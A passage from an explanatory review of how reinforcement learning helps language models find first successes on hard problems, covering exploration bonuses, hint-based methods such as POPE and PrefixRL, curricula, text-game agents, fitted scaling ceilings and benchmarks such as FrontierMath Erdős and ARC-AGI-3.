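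The methods that reward novelty in failed attempts had mixed results. Answer-count bonuses led to more first successes in training, but on the 996 hardest problems those successes did not improve test scores. Punjwani and Goldblum dropped the reward for novel failures. Their bonus, like the ordinary reward, is zero when every attempt in a group fails, so it can help with an unsolved problem only if what the model learns on other problems carries over. Rewarding novel failures, the part of the game bonuses that mattered most for finding a first success, has thus transferred least well to language models.

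Keeping a record of past attempts transfers better to language models, though its purpose changes. A game agent needs only one good policy, so it doesn't matter if its behaviour becomes almost fixed once the bonuses fade. But people often sample a language model several times and want the attempts to differ. Song and colleagues point out that a bonus based on the whole training history could reward a group of identical answers if the model had rarely given that answer before. A penalty for repetition within a group could let the model give the same eight different wrong answers in every round. In their experiments, the history-based bonus was better for solving training problems and the group penalty was better for keeping variety, so combining them might work best.

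The noisy-television problem also affects language models. A model can always produce another unfamiliar string of text, just as an agent can always watch another frame of static. Masking the final answer or giving the bonus only for correct solutions reduces the opportunity to earn it this way, but each also limits what the bonus can encourage.

Dividing the work into two phases, as Go-Explore does, has given the largest gains so far. Another reason to separate the phases for language models is that they have general abilities to lose, whereas an Atari agent starts with none. But Go-Explore's search could make progress before scoring any points, while the language-model explorer earns its bonus only after solving a problem. Training it on the 996 problems that Llama failed in every attempt would be a much harder test than the benchmarks used so far.

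## Hints, partial solutions and curricula

With exploration bonuses, the model still has to find its first success on its own. Other methods start it closer to a solution, much as Go-Explore returns an agent to a distant room and has it explore from there. The model might get the first lines of a written solution, or train on a few worked examples before it tries harder problems.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, show how common all-fail groups can be. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each of the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems in DAPO's training set, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model solved fewer than half of the problems even once. For their main experiments, they collected 256 harder problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt so that a problem would not look hard merely because the model ran out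 of tokens.

### Why the usual remedies failed

Qu and colleagues first tried an entropy bonus. Given eight attempts per problem, the resulting model solved about as many of the hard problems as one trained with ordinary GRPO. With the bonus, the model's choice of tokens also became increasingly random early in training, and the model never recovered.

They also loosened the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, so that the model could learn more from a rare success. The model still did not solve more problems, and its output again became more random. A rare correct solution contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. One large update lowers the probability of the model's usual tokens but does not enable it to write the whole solution. The tokens that gain most are often words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which almost anything can follow. Repeated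 updates of this kind produce what Qu and colleagues call an entropy explosion.

Another option is to train directly for pass@k, which rewards the model if any of k attempts succeeds. In the version tested, a wrong attempt gets some credit when others in its group succeed, so training discourages alternative approaches less. If one of eight attempts is right and k is 4, each wrong attempt gets 43 per cent of the right one's reward. This shrinks the difference in reward between right and wrong attempts when right ones are rare and the difference matters most. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero, as in ordinary training. Models trained with larger values of k solved fewer hard problems.

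These results come from one 4B model and one set of problems, and they don't cover bonuses for new answers or unusual hidden states. But the failure of pass@k training and looser limits here is unsurprising, because they can only change how the model learns from a success after it has found one.

### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues tested whether practice on easier problems helps a model solve hard ones by adding 256 problems that the model solved about 30 per cent of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, then stalled, and ended up solving fewer of them than a model trained on the hard problems alone. Results were even worse when the added problems had a 60 per cent success rate.

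They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier research on plateaus in reinforcement learning. The learner keeps improving where it already earns rewards, and this holds back progress elsewhere. A toy model shows part of the cause. If a single adjustable number controls the probability p of solving a problem, the average policy gradient update is proportional to p(1 − p). The average update for a problem with p = 0.3 is then about 200 times as large as for one with p = 0.001. The network uses the same weights for both problems, so changes that help with the first can make the second harder to solve.

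To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained a model on just one hard problem and one easy one. With the hard problem alone, the model received no reward until it happened to solve it, then learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject made it learn the hard one much more slowly. An equally easy but closely related problem did far less harm, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it slightly sped up learning or slowed it down.

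This fits two earlier results. Song and colleagues found that training on solved problems made a model's answers to unsolved ones less varied, and Sun and colleagues found that easier puzzles helped with HAS only when they used the same skill. So training on some problems could help a model solve others that its base model can't, but this seems to depend on how closely the problems are related.

Interference may not explain the whole slowdown in the larger experiment. If all runs had the same number of steps, adding 256 easy problems would halve the number of attempts at each hard one, and adding 1,000 would cut it to about a fifth. With fewer attempts at each, a run would solve fewer hard problems even without interference.

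### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues propose Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), which adds the beginning of a known solution to each hard problem. The solutions come from people or, in some cases, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The algorithm cuts each solution at several evenly spaced points and picks the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

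Half of the hard prompts include a partial solution as a hint and tell the model to study it and continue from where it stops. Training changes the probabilities only of tokens that the model wrote itself, so the model never learns to copy the hint.

The table gives results after training, all without hints. HMMT is a mathematics competition organized by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
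|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 77.3% | 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 81.4% | 63.8% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 82.6% | 67.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 82.5% | 62.8% |
| Hard with hints and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 83.9% | 67.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| Hard with hints and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 84.3% | 70.4% |
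| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 64.1% | 48.1% |

Hints helped in every mixture, and helped most when there were many easy problems. But most of the improvement on the hard problems came from ordinary training, which raised pass@16 by about 25 percentage points; hints added another 10. The base model also solved 7.4 per cent of the 256 hard problems in 16 attempts, even though it had failed each of them 128 times during selection, so some were evidently difficult for the model but still solvable.

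The model trained on these same hard problems and saw part of the solution half the time, so a good score on them may partly reflect memory of the hints. The competitions are a better test of general ability. When the model trained only on hard problems, hints added 1.2 points on AIME 2025, less than one problem out of 30, and 3.7 points on HMMT.

### How a hint helps when it is gone

Qu and colleagues suggest why practice with a hint can help a model solve the same problem without one. In their account, the hint brings the model to a point from which it can succeed, and training teaches it to finish from there. Without the hint, the model then only has to reach a similar point.

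Reasoning models make this easier because they often go back over earlier steps. A model that restates the hint, checks it or starts again trains on text close to what it might write without the hint. To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the partial solution it was given as a hint. As they had expected, the model then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

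Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reuse your FLOPs* that training only on problems that came with a partial solution still substantially improved results on the original problems. They call this back-generalization, since the model gets better at the part of the solution that comes before the point where it started practicing. Their method, PrefixRL, normally trains on the original problems as well.

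In controlled tests, PrefixRL was better than standard training at getting the model to abandon a poor strategy, even when the supplied opening used that strategy, so the model did not simply learn to reproduce the opening. Setlur and colleagues suggest that more frequent successes let the model learn sooner which approaches work.

The PrefixRL paper also proves that training with partial solutions need not conflict with the original goal. If all the partial solutions come from correct full solutions, and some version of the model could write those full solutions, then the best model for the mix of original problems and problems with partial solutions is also the best for the original problems alone. In an artificial worst case, the number of samples standard training needs grows exponentially with solution length. PrefixRL needs far fewer because it learns the last steps first and works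 backwards, like the backward algorithm that trains a player from the routes Go-Explore finds.

### What the hint contains

Imitating full solutions left the model worse than the base model on both competitions. Qu and colleagues think the human solutions were too different from the model's own reasoning, so copying them disrupted abilities it already had. Distillation worked much better in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, but there the model learned from long solutions written by another reasoning model.

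A hint can be a general concept or principle instead of the start of a solution. *KnowRL* (2026) describes methods that use such hints, including one in which the model reads a solution and writes its own abstract hints. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals more of a solution when the model is failing and less as it improves, so that the model doesn't get help it no longer needs.

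*Beacon* (2026) trains models to solve visual problems with tools. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves it and writes a hint that leaves out the answer. The model tries again with the hint, but the update treats its new attempts as responses to the original prompt. This directly raises the probability of a successful solution without the hint, whereas POPE relies on transfer from the version of a problem with a hint to the version without one.

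A hint can also give away the hard part of a problem, so that the model succeeds without learning to do that part. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a second model to write hints, and rewards that model when what the first model learns is likely to carry over to the problem without a hint.

In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares each of the model's attempts with a reference solution and scores it from 1 to 5. The judge is another copy of the base model, and the model being trained never sees the solution. Two wrong attempts can earn different rewards if one gets closer to a correct method. This applies to math problems the kind of partial reward that helped Sun and colleagues' model learn to solve Manufactoria puzzles.

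The judge is much more accurate when it is given the reference solution. On mathematics problems, the average of its rates of accepting wrong attempts and rejecting right ones was 17.8 per cent with the correct solution, 39.2 per cent without a solution and 50.4 per cent with a solution to a different problem.

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on problems it had failed 64 times. Its pass@16 on the November 2025 HMMT competition rose from 68.4 per cent to between 69.8 and 71.5, depending on whether the judge scored whole attempts or each stage of them, while ordinary GRPO ended at 67.6. Accuracy improved more than coverage. After a further stage of ordinary training, pass@1 on AIME 2026 was 61.7 or 63.4 per cent, compared with 58.8 when GRPO was used in both stages.

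### A curriculum at the edge of coverage

A curriculum arranges training problems so that the model meets harder ones as it improves. In the version by Cai and colleagues, each round begins by finding out what the model can currently solve. They sample up to 256 attempts per problem, repeat this three times, and sort the problems by the average position of the first correct attempt:

| Group | First correct attempt |
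|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | None in 256 |

A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems. The student learns to imitate these solutions before it trains with GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty. That range should include enough problems the student sometimes solves, since Beyond problems alone would mostly produce all-fail groups. After three rounds, average pass@256 over five models and three benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points above the base models. Standard RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

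The improvement was uneven. On MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 73.6 to 88.0 per cent with the curriculum and fell to 55.4 per cent with standard training. But Qwen3-8B did better with standard training than with the curriculum, both on MATH500 and on AIME 2025 (36.7 per cent compared with 33.3).

Part of the gain may come from learning to give complete, well-organized answers. Cai and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2 per cent of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts. Xiang and colleagues measured 43.1 per cent for a model of the same name in 16 attempts, even with its thinking mode off. The two teams may have used different prompts or length limits. If many of the base model's attempts in the curriculum study failed because of their format or length, training could raise pass@256 without adding much mathematical ability.

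The training data suggest something similar. In the first round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model imitated 25 teacher solutions and then trained only on the 113 Beyond problems. The number of Easy problems rose from 141 to 1,070 out of 1,948. So few examples probably did not teach the model separate techniques for some 900 problems, and it more plausibly learned better general habits. The teacher had been instructed to check its work midway, try another approach and confirm its reasoning at the end.

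No run separates the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of choosing the difficulty range. The counts of individual problems are also hard to rely on. Cai and colleagues report that 226 of the 538 problems that the base models could not solve became solvable. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they count 86 unsolved problems at the start, while its benchmark scores imply 53. The study is good evidence that a little outside help can change a model a great deal, but weaker evidence that the model gained new mathematical ability.

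### Returning to earlier states in text games

Text adventure games offer a closer parallel to Go-Explore because they have real states to return to. In Zork1, the player explores an underground world by typing commands of up to five words from a vocabulary of 697. This gives about 160 trillion possible commands at each step, nearly all of them meaningless.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) introduces GLoW, an agent built to play such games. It keeps an archive of the states it has visited and a record of its five highest-scoring attempts. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the record and estimates how many points the agent has scored from each important state and how many it might score if it got past whatever stopped it. It uses these estimates to choose a state from the archive.

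The agent returns to that state by replaying the commands that led there, then makes three attempts of up to 50 steps. After each attempt, the language model compares the attempts so far and notes which choices seemed to help. In Zork1, for instance, the agent reaches a cellar but cannot get past a troll without a sword. Taking the sword earns no points, so the score alone would not show that it matters. By comparing attempts, the language model can work out that the agent should go back for the sword.

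The table compares average scores with those of two other agents related to Go-Explore. Intelligent Go-Explore also uses a language model to choose states, while XTX trains neural networks by imitation and reinforcement learning.

| Game | GLoW, 1,000 steps | Intelligent Go-Explore, 1,000 steps | XTX, 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 73.0 | 44.3 | 103.4 |
| Ludicorp | 73.7 | 28.3 | 78.8 |
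| Deephome | 75.0 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| Enchanter | 61.7 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |

GLoW came close to XTX's scores on several games with 800 times fewer steps, though XTX scored much higher on Zork1. The Intelligent Go-Explore scores come from Kim and Hwang's own version of that agent. GLoW and Intelligent Go-Explore, the two language-model agents, each played each game only three times.

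The choice of state seems to matter. When the language model received the best attempts but did not first estimate each state's potential, GLoW's average fell from 73.0 to 62.0 on Zork1 and from 75.0 to 61.3 on Deephome. But scores varied so much between runs that neither drop is firm evidence on its own.

GLoW doesn't train the language model. It keeps its discoveries in notes, and without them the model would play no better than before. The model may also have read about some of these games, since Zork1 and Enchanter have been on sale since the 1980s. The result therefore shows that prior knowledge can make a Go-Explore search much more efficient, but not whether reinforcement learning expands a model's coverage.

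### Choosing a partial solution

Returning to an earlier point is even easier when the task is to write a solution, because a program only has to put the text written up to that point back into the prompt. Tree search uses this to branch from partial solutions and to go back when a branch fails. Yang and colleagues say it can find solutions that sampling complete answers would miss.

It is much harder to know which partial solution to return to. A text game awards points along the way, and even in Montezuma's Revenge, reaching a new room indicates progress. But half a proof usually earns no reward, and a new way of starting one may be wrong.

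Researchers can judge a partial solution by having the model finish it many times and counting the successes. Setlur and colleagues did this for five problems, starting from longer and longer openings of a correct solution. Accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key step, such as using a particular lemma, and then jumped. Before that step, the success count doesn't distinguish an opening that leads towards the solution from one that doesn't.

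This test also requires many completions. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a partial solution succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 completions, all of them failures. Testing 20 points in a single attempt would take 6,000. POPE avoids most of this sampling because it starts from a solution already known to be correct and only has to find where to cut it.

### Whether hints count as exploration

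When a model learns from hints, a person or a stronger model may have already done the exploring by finding the key step. Reinforcement learning then makes the weaker model better at using that step. On this view, hints show that developers can raise the base model's ceiling by adding information, but not that a model can get past that ceiling by exploring. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), which places hints at the hardest steps of a solution, calls its dependence on a stronger model a "structural boundary condition of the method".

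Suppose a model solves a problem once in 16,000 attempts on its own and once in 16 with a hint. The hint makes the search a thousand times shorter, so the model needs only about 16 attempts on average to find a solution.

Qu and colleagues reply that the model does all of the exploring in POPE through its own attempts. It must complete the solution and then solve the problem without the hint. Their results support part of this reply. Models that imitated the full solutions had more information than those that saw only an opening but did much worse, so practice added something that the solutions alone did not.

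But this shows that hints and practice work well together, not that practice could have replaced the hints. POPE resembles Salimans and Chen's work on Montezuma's Revenge, where a person had found the route and the agent had to learn to play reliably. Go-Explore was a greater achievement in exploration because it found its own route.

PrefixRL is closer to Go-Explore in this respect. Setlur and colleagues get their solutions mainly from the base model, by sampling each problem until one attempt succeeds. They then train the same model, a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, starting from parts of those solutions. PrefixRL reached the same training reward as imitating the solutions and then running ordinary reinforcement learning, but used half the computation, including that used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the training problems was more than three times as high.

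In their theory, the number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts it took to find a solution. A problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts would need about twice as many updates as one it solves once in a thousand, but finding the first solution would still take a thousand times as many samples.

No teacher is involved here, but the base model has already solved every training problem. By the definitions used so far, learning to solve these problems more often is sharpening at any budget large enough to include that first success. It is therefore hard to show expansion using partial solutions, because those from outside may supply the new coverage themselves, and those from the base model are for problems already within its coverage.

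A model trained only on its own partial solutions might still solve problems outside the training set that its base model fails, even when the base model gets as many attempts as it took to find those solutions. Setlur and colleagues report that pass@1 on AIME 2025 was 12 per cent higher than with the strongest alternative, but pass@1 cannot show whether the trained model solved any problems that the base model could not solve with more attempts.

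The source of a hint may not matter to someone who only wants a more capable model. Most mathematics training sets already include human solutions, and it would be wasteful to ignore them. The source matters when nobody has solved the problem, because no one can then supply an opening or a reference solution, and the model has to rely on what it learned from other problems and on its own search. Qu and colleagues also expect hints to fail on some problems that people have solved, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge may be unable to continue from a correct start.

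## Whether better exploration would prolong the gains from scaling

AI labs have sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. "Runway" here means how much further this scaling can go before its gains become small.

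If sharpening alone can still produce large gains, developers can keep improving the model for some time without it finding anything new. If coverage soon becomes the limit, more reinforcement learning will bring little improvement until someone trains a better base model. If better exploration can extend coverage at an acceptable cost, the gains could continue with the same base model. Which of these is true may depend on the task.

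In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, which left plenty of room for sharpening. On some benchmarks, almost no room remains. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025 for a model with a trillion parameters. Further gains have to come from harder problems, on which successes are rarer.

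### What brute force costs

The simplest way to find rare successes is to sample more. If a model solves a problem once in N rollouts on average, it needs an average of N rollouts to reach its first success. The benefit of a larger sampling budget therefore depends on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty.

Suppose the success rates on a set of problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 1 down to 1 in 10 billion. As many problems then have rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The share of problems with at least one success in N rollouts is very nearly

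(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ 23.03

where 23.03 is the natural logarithm of 10 billion. If a rollout has 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, each rollout costs one cent:

| Rollouts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Cost per unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5% | $1 |
| 1,000 | 32.5% | $10 |
| 10,000 | 42.5% | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | 62.5% | $10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 82.5% | $1,000,000 |

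Each tenfold increase in rollouts takes ten times the computation and adds the same ten percentage points. Researchers call such gains log-linear because they form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation.

An exploration method that made every rare success ten times as common would have the same effect as one tenfold increase in rollouts. It could reach the same score with a tenth as many rollouts, or add ten points with the same number. This gain would come only once, because the next ten points would again need ten times as many rollouts.

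Exploration can help much more when what a model learns on one problem carries over to others. On a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 70 per cent makes a complete success about 840 times as likely. Saving progress and resuming from it, as Go-Explore does, can help even more. Exploration would prolong the gains from scaling most if each new success made the next one easier to find.

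Nobody knows how success rates on valuable problems are distributed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that pass@N depends mainly on problems with success rates near 1/N, so allowing more attempts helps only if many problems are just out of reach at the current number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for such problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the set 32 times and ruled out the possibility that 100 more attempts would solve many more problems. Even after pooling runs from many models, Epoch estimated that the share of problems within their reach was probably below 70 per cent.

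OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Earlier models probably could not have reached that score with more attempts. This figure and the earlier one may not cover the same problems, but a limit estimated by repeatedly sampling one generation of models is evidently of little use for predicting how the next will perform.

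### Ceilings fitted to training curves

Khatri and colleagues tried to measure the runway directly. They trained an 8B model on mathematics and, every 100 steps, measured its average success rate over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. They then fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation at which half the possible gain has been made, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

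The ScaleRL recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs, and a B of about 2 in one set of comparisons. With B at exactly 2, a run achieves 90 per cent of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times. Nearly all of the gain after the halfway point would therefore come within one tenfold increase in computation. The curve also predicted results well over the range tested. In the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

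The ceiling, A, depended on much more than the base model. In early comparisons, computing the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. Varying the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 made almost no difference when the total number of rollouts stayed the same. Because more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling, the base model must have been able to learn more than the lower ceiling suggested.

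The remaining ceiling of 0.61 is specific to one combination of model, recipe and data. Training reused the same set of about 52,000 problems, so new problems might have raised it. ScaleRL also leaves groups in which every attempt fails out of the update, and does nothing else to find a first success on those problems. Khatri and colleagues did not test a novelty bonus. The ceiling, A, measures average accuracy, so a model could approach it while its coverage grew or shrank.

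Their method could still show whether exploration prolongs the gains. If adding a bonus to a recipe lowers C_mid but leaves A unchanged, the recipe approaches the same ceiling with less compute, whereas a higher A means the ceiling itself has risen. Exploration-Distillation may have raised the ceiling, since it beat an ordinary run that had four times as many steps, but one longer run is not enough to locate the ceiling.

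A fitted ceiling can also be unreliable if the run stops too early. Cheng and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both a curve with a ceiling and a straight log-linear line to the first 200 steps, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, almost doubling the computation, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the curve with a ceiling had predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

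Cheng and colleagues think that most runs end long before a plateau appears. Their theory also shows that a model can follow either shape for a while just by shifting probability among strategies it already has, so a long log-linear rise does not mean that the model is discovering new strategies. Microsoft AI reports such a rise over many thousands of steps, with pass@1 curves as its main evidence. These curves are good evidence that the gains had not yet ended, but they do not show whether sharpening or expansion was prolonging them.

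### What a better base model adds

Tang and colleagues trained two base models, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion, under the same configuration. After 3,600 steps, the larger model scored 89.06 per cent on AIME 2024 and 83.28 per cent on AIME 2025. The smaller model reached only 71.72 and 63.54 per cent after 5,200 steps, and Tang and colleagues conclude that increasing model size raises the maximum performance that training can reach.

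The comparison favours the larger model because each of its steps takes more computation. It uses 63 billion parameters for each token, while the smaller one uses 7.4 billion. If their answers were equally long, the smaller model could have trained for about 30,000 steps with the same computation. Khatri and colleagues instead compared models by computation. A model with 16 experts (sub-networks of which only some handle each token) passed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, though that figure excludes the extra computation for pretraining. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which discusses these results in a later revision, calls model scale the most powerful of the ways to scale that Khatri and colleagues tested.

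Better pretraining can also make later reinforcement learning more productive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study both stages together because running both many times on ordinary language models would cost too much. They could predict performance after reinforcement learning from how well the model had learned its pretraining data. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose at a rate roughly proportional to the number of pretraining tokens.

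These results support the view that better base models move the limit, but they do not rule out other ways of moving it. Tang and colleagues also trained the 104-billion-parameter base model to imitate solutions from a model that had finished the first stage of reinforcement learning, apparently the trillion-parameter one. The smaller model then scored 86.2 per cent on AIME 2024, about 15 points more than it had reached through its own reinforcement learning. It was therefore capable of much better solutions than it had learned by itself. Better exploration might have found some of them, although imitating a larger model may be a more efficient way to learn them.

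The trillion-parameter model also improved after a restart. Tang and colleagues collected its shortest correct solutions, removed redundant parts, trained the original base model to imitate them and then resumed reinforcement learning. The AIME 2025 score rose from 83.3 to 87.3 per cent after imitation and to 91.6 per cent after further reinforcement learning. The procedure resembles Exploration-Distillation without a novelty bonus, which is another reason to suspect that much of that method's gain came from the restart.

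Few forecasts for reinforcement learning explicitly depend on exploration. Tang and colleagues come close to making one when they write that large pretrained models have enormous untapped potential that only continued exploration can unlock. But they also regard pretrained knowledge as an upper bound, so on their view exploration would prolong the gains only up to that bound. BroRL, the experiment with 512 rollouts per problem, suggests a more optimistic forecast because it attributes the model's earlier plateau to a lack of exploration. The model then gained about a point, which is weak evidence that gains would continue for long.

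### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems are a demanding test of whether a model can find something new, because there is no known solution to copy. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, so a correct guess without a proof earns no credit.

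Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different settings. These are all the conjectures it resolved:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
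|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom take this as a sign that spending more solves more problems. The official run cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so eleven times the spending raised the number of problems solved from two to five. This comparison is a poor measure of the return on brute force, because some of the money went on problems that Astra had already solved.

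They also attempted 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. The average success rate on these attempts was probably below about 1.7 per cent. At $500 an attempt, a conjecture with a success rate of 1 in 100 would cost about $50,000 to resolve, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $5 million. The rollouts in the earlier calculation cost a cent each, so brute force becomes unaffordable at much higher success rates on problems like these.

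The limit did not last long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Without knowing how many attempts and how much computation produced those proofs, we cannot separate the effect of a stronger model from that of a larger search.

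Extensive training evidently did not reduce Astra to one approach per problem. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of conjecture 126 also used three. But they warn that solutions to open problems often recombine existing ideas, so a new theorem does not by itself show that the model used a step its base model would never take.

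Exploration can also happen within a single attempt. Astra could work for up to 72 hours, running code, assigning work to other copies of itself, checking parts of a proof and changing its approach. A model that explores reliably in this way should also reach more first successes in training, even without a novelty bonus.

### Exploring unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests this sort of exploration more directly. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which created the test, lists exploration as one of the four abilities it measures. Untrained people can solve every game.

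Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. On the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for Astra of 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter.

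Progress between models can be measured only on the same harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness, so the rise on that harness was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. The often-repeated comparison of 7.8 with 99.9 per cent mixes the two harnesses.

At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 98.6 per cent with the other. The model was the same, so the 36-point gain came from better access to its own earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Atari scores similarly depended on whether an agent could return to saved states. Some of the apparent limit on exploration may therefore be a limit on memory, which developers can relax without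 any training.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they solved a game. RND, which started with no knowledge of ladders, keys or doors, needed almost 2 billion frames to exceed the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge. Prior knowledge seems to have replaced most of the trial and error in ARC Prize's new games. These games are also easier to explore than many real tasks, because they have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals.

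Neither benchmark shows what reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Separating the contributions would require pass@k for Astra and its base model on the same problems, up to a large k. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier model.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 rose log-linearly during reinforcement learning, which Meta takes to mean that the model became more reliable without losing diversity. But the pass@k curves are for training problems, and 16 attempts are too few to test for a ceiling, because the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that even a comparison at large k would be an imperfect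 measure of what a base model supports.

### What Montezuma's Revenge predicts

On Atari, exploration bonuses produced large gains in a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, but little overall improvement across the 60 games that Ali Taïga and colleagues tested.

If language models follow the same pattern, better exploration will help most on tasks where a model has the necessary abilities but almost never combines them in a way that succeeds. It will add little where the model already succeeds fairly often, because ordinary training can reinforce those successes. It will also add little where the model lacks knowledge that it can't gain through trial and error.

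Cheng and colleagues' results fit part of this prediction. Training Qwen3-14B on mathematics lowered its pass@1024 on AIME 2024, where the base model was already strong. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the same training raised pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. They find that large gains in coverage generally appear where initial coverage is low. The training had no exploration bonus, so the results do not show how much further better exploration would raise coverage.

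Giving a model hints is an easy way to find the tasks on which poor exploration limits it. If the model fails a problem thousands of times but often succeeds after a short hint, it can already do most of the work and mainly needs to find the missing step. If it still fails when given most of the solution, a better base model is more likely to help than better exploration. The test is imperfect because the hint may supply knowledge that the model lacks.

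An average score could understate the benefit of better exploration. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model sometimes solves 70, lacks the knowledge to solve 20, and fails the other 10 only because it doesn't explore enough. Perfect exploration would then add at most 10 points to the average. But those 10 tasks might include open problems like the Erdős conjectures, where a single success is valuable and nobody can provide a hint.
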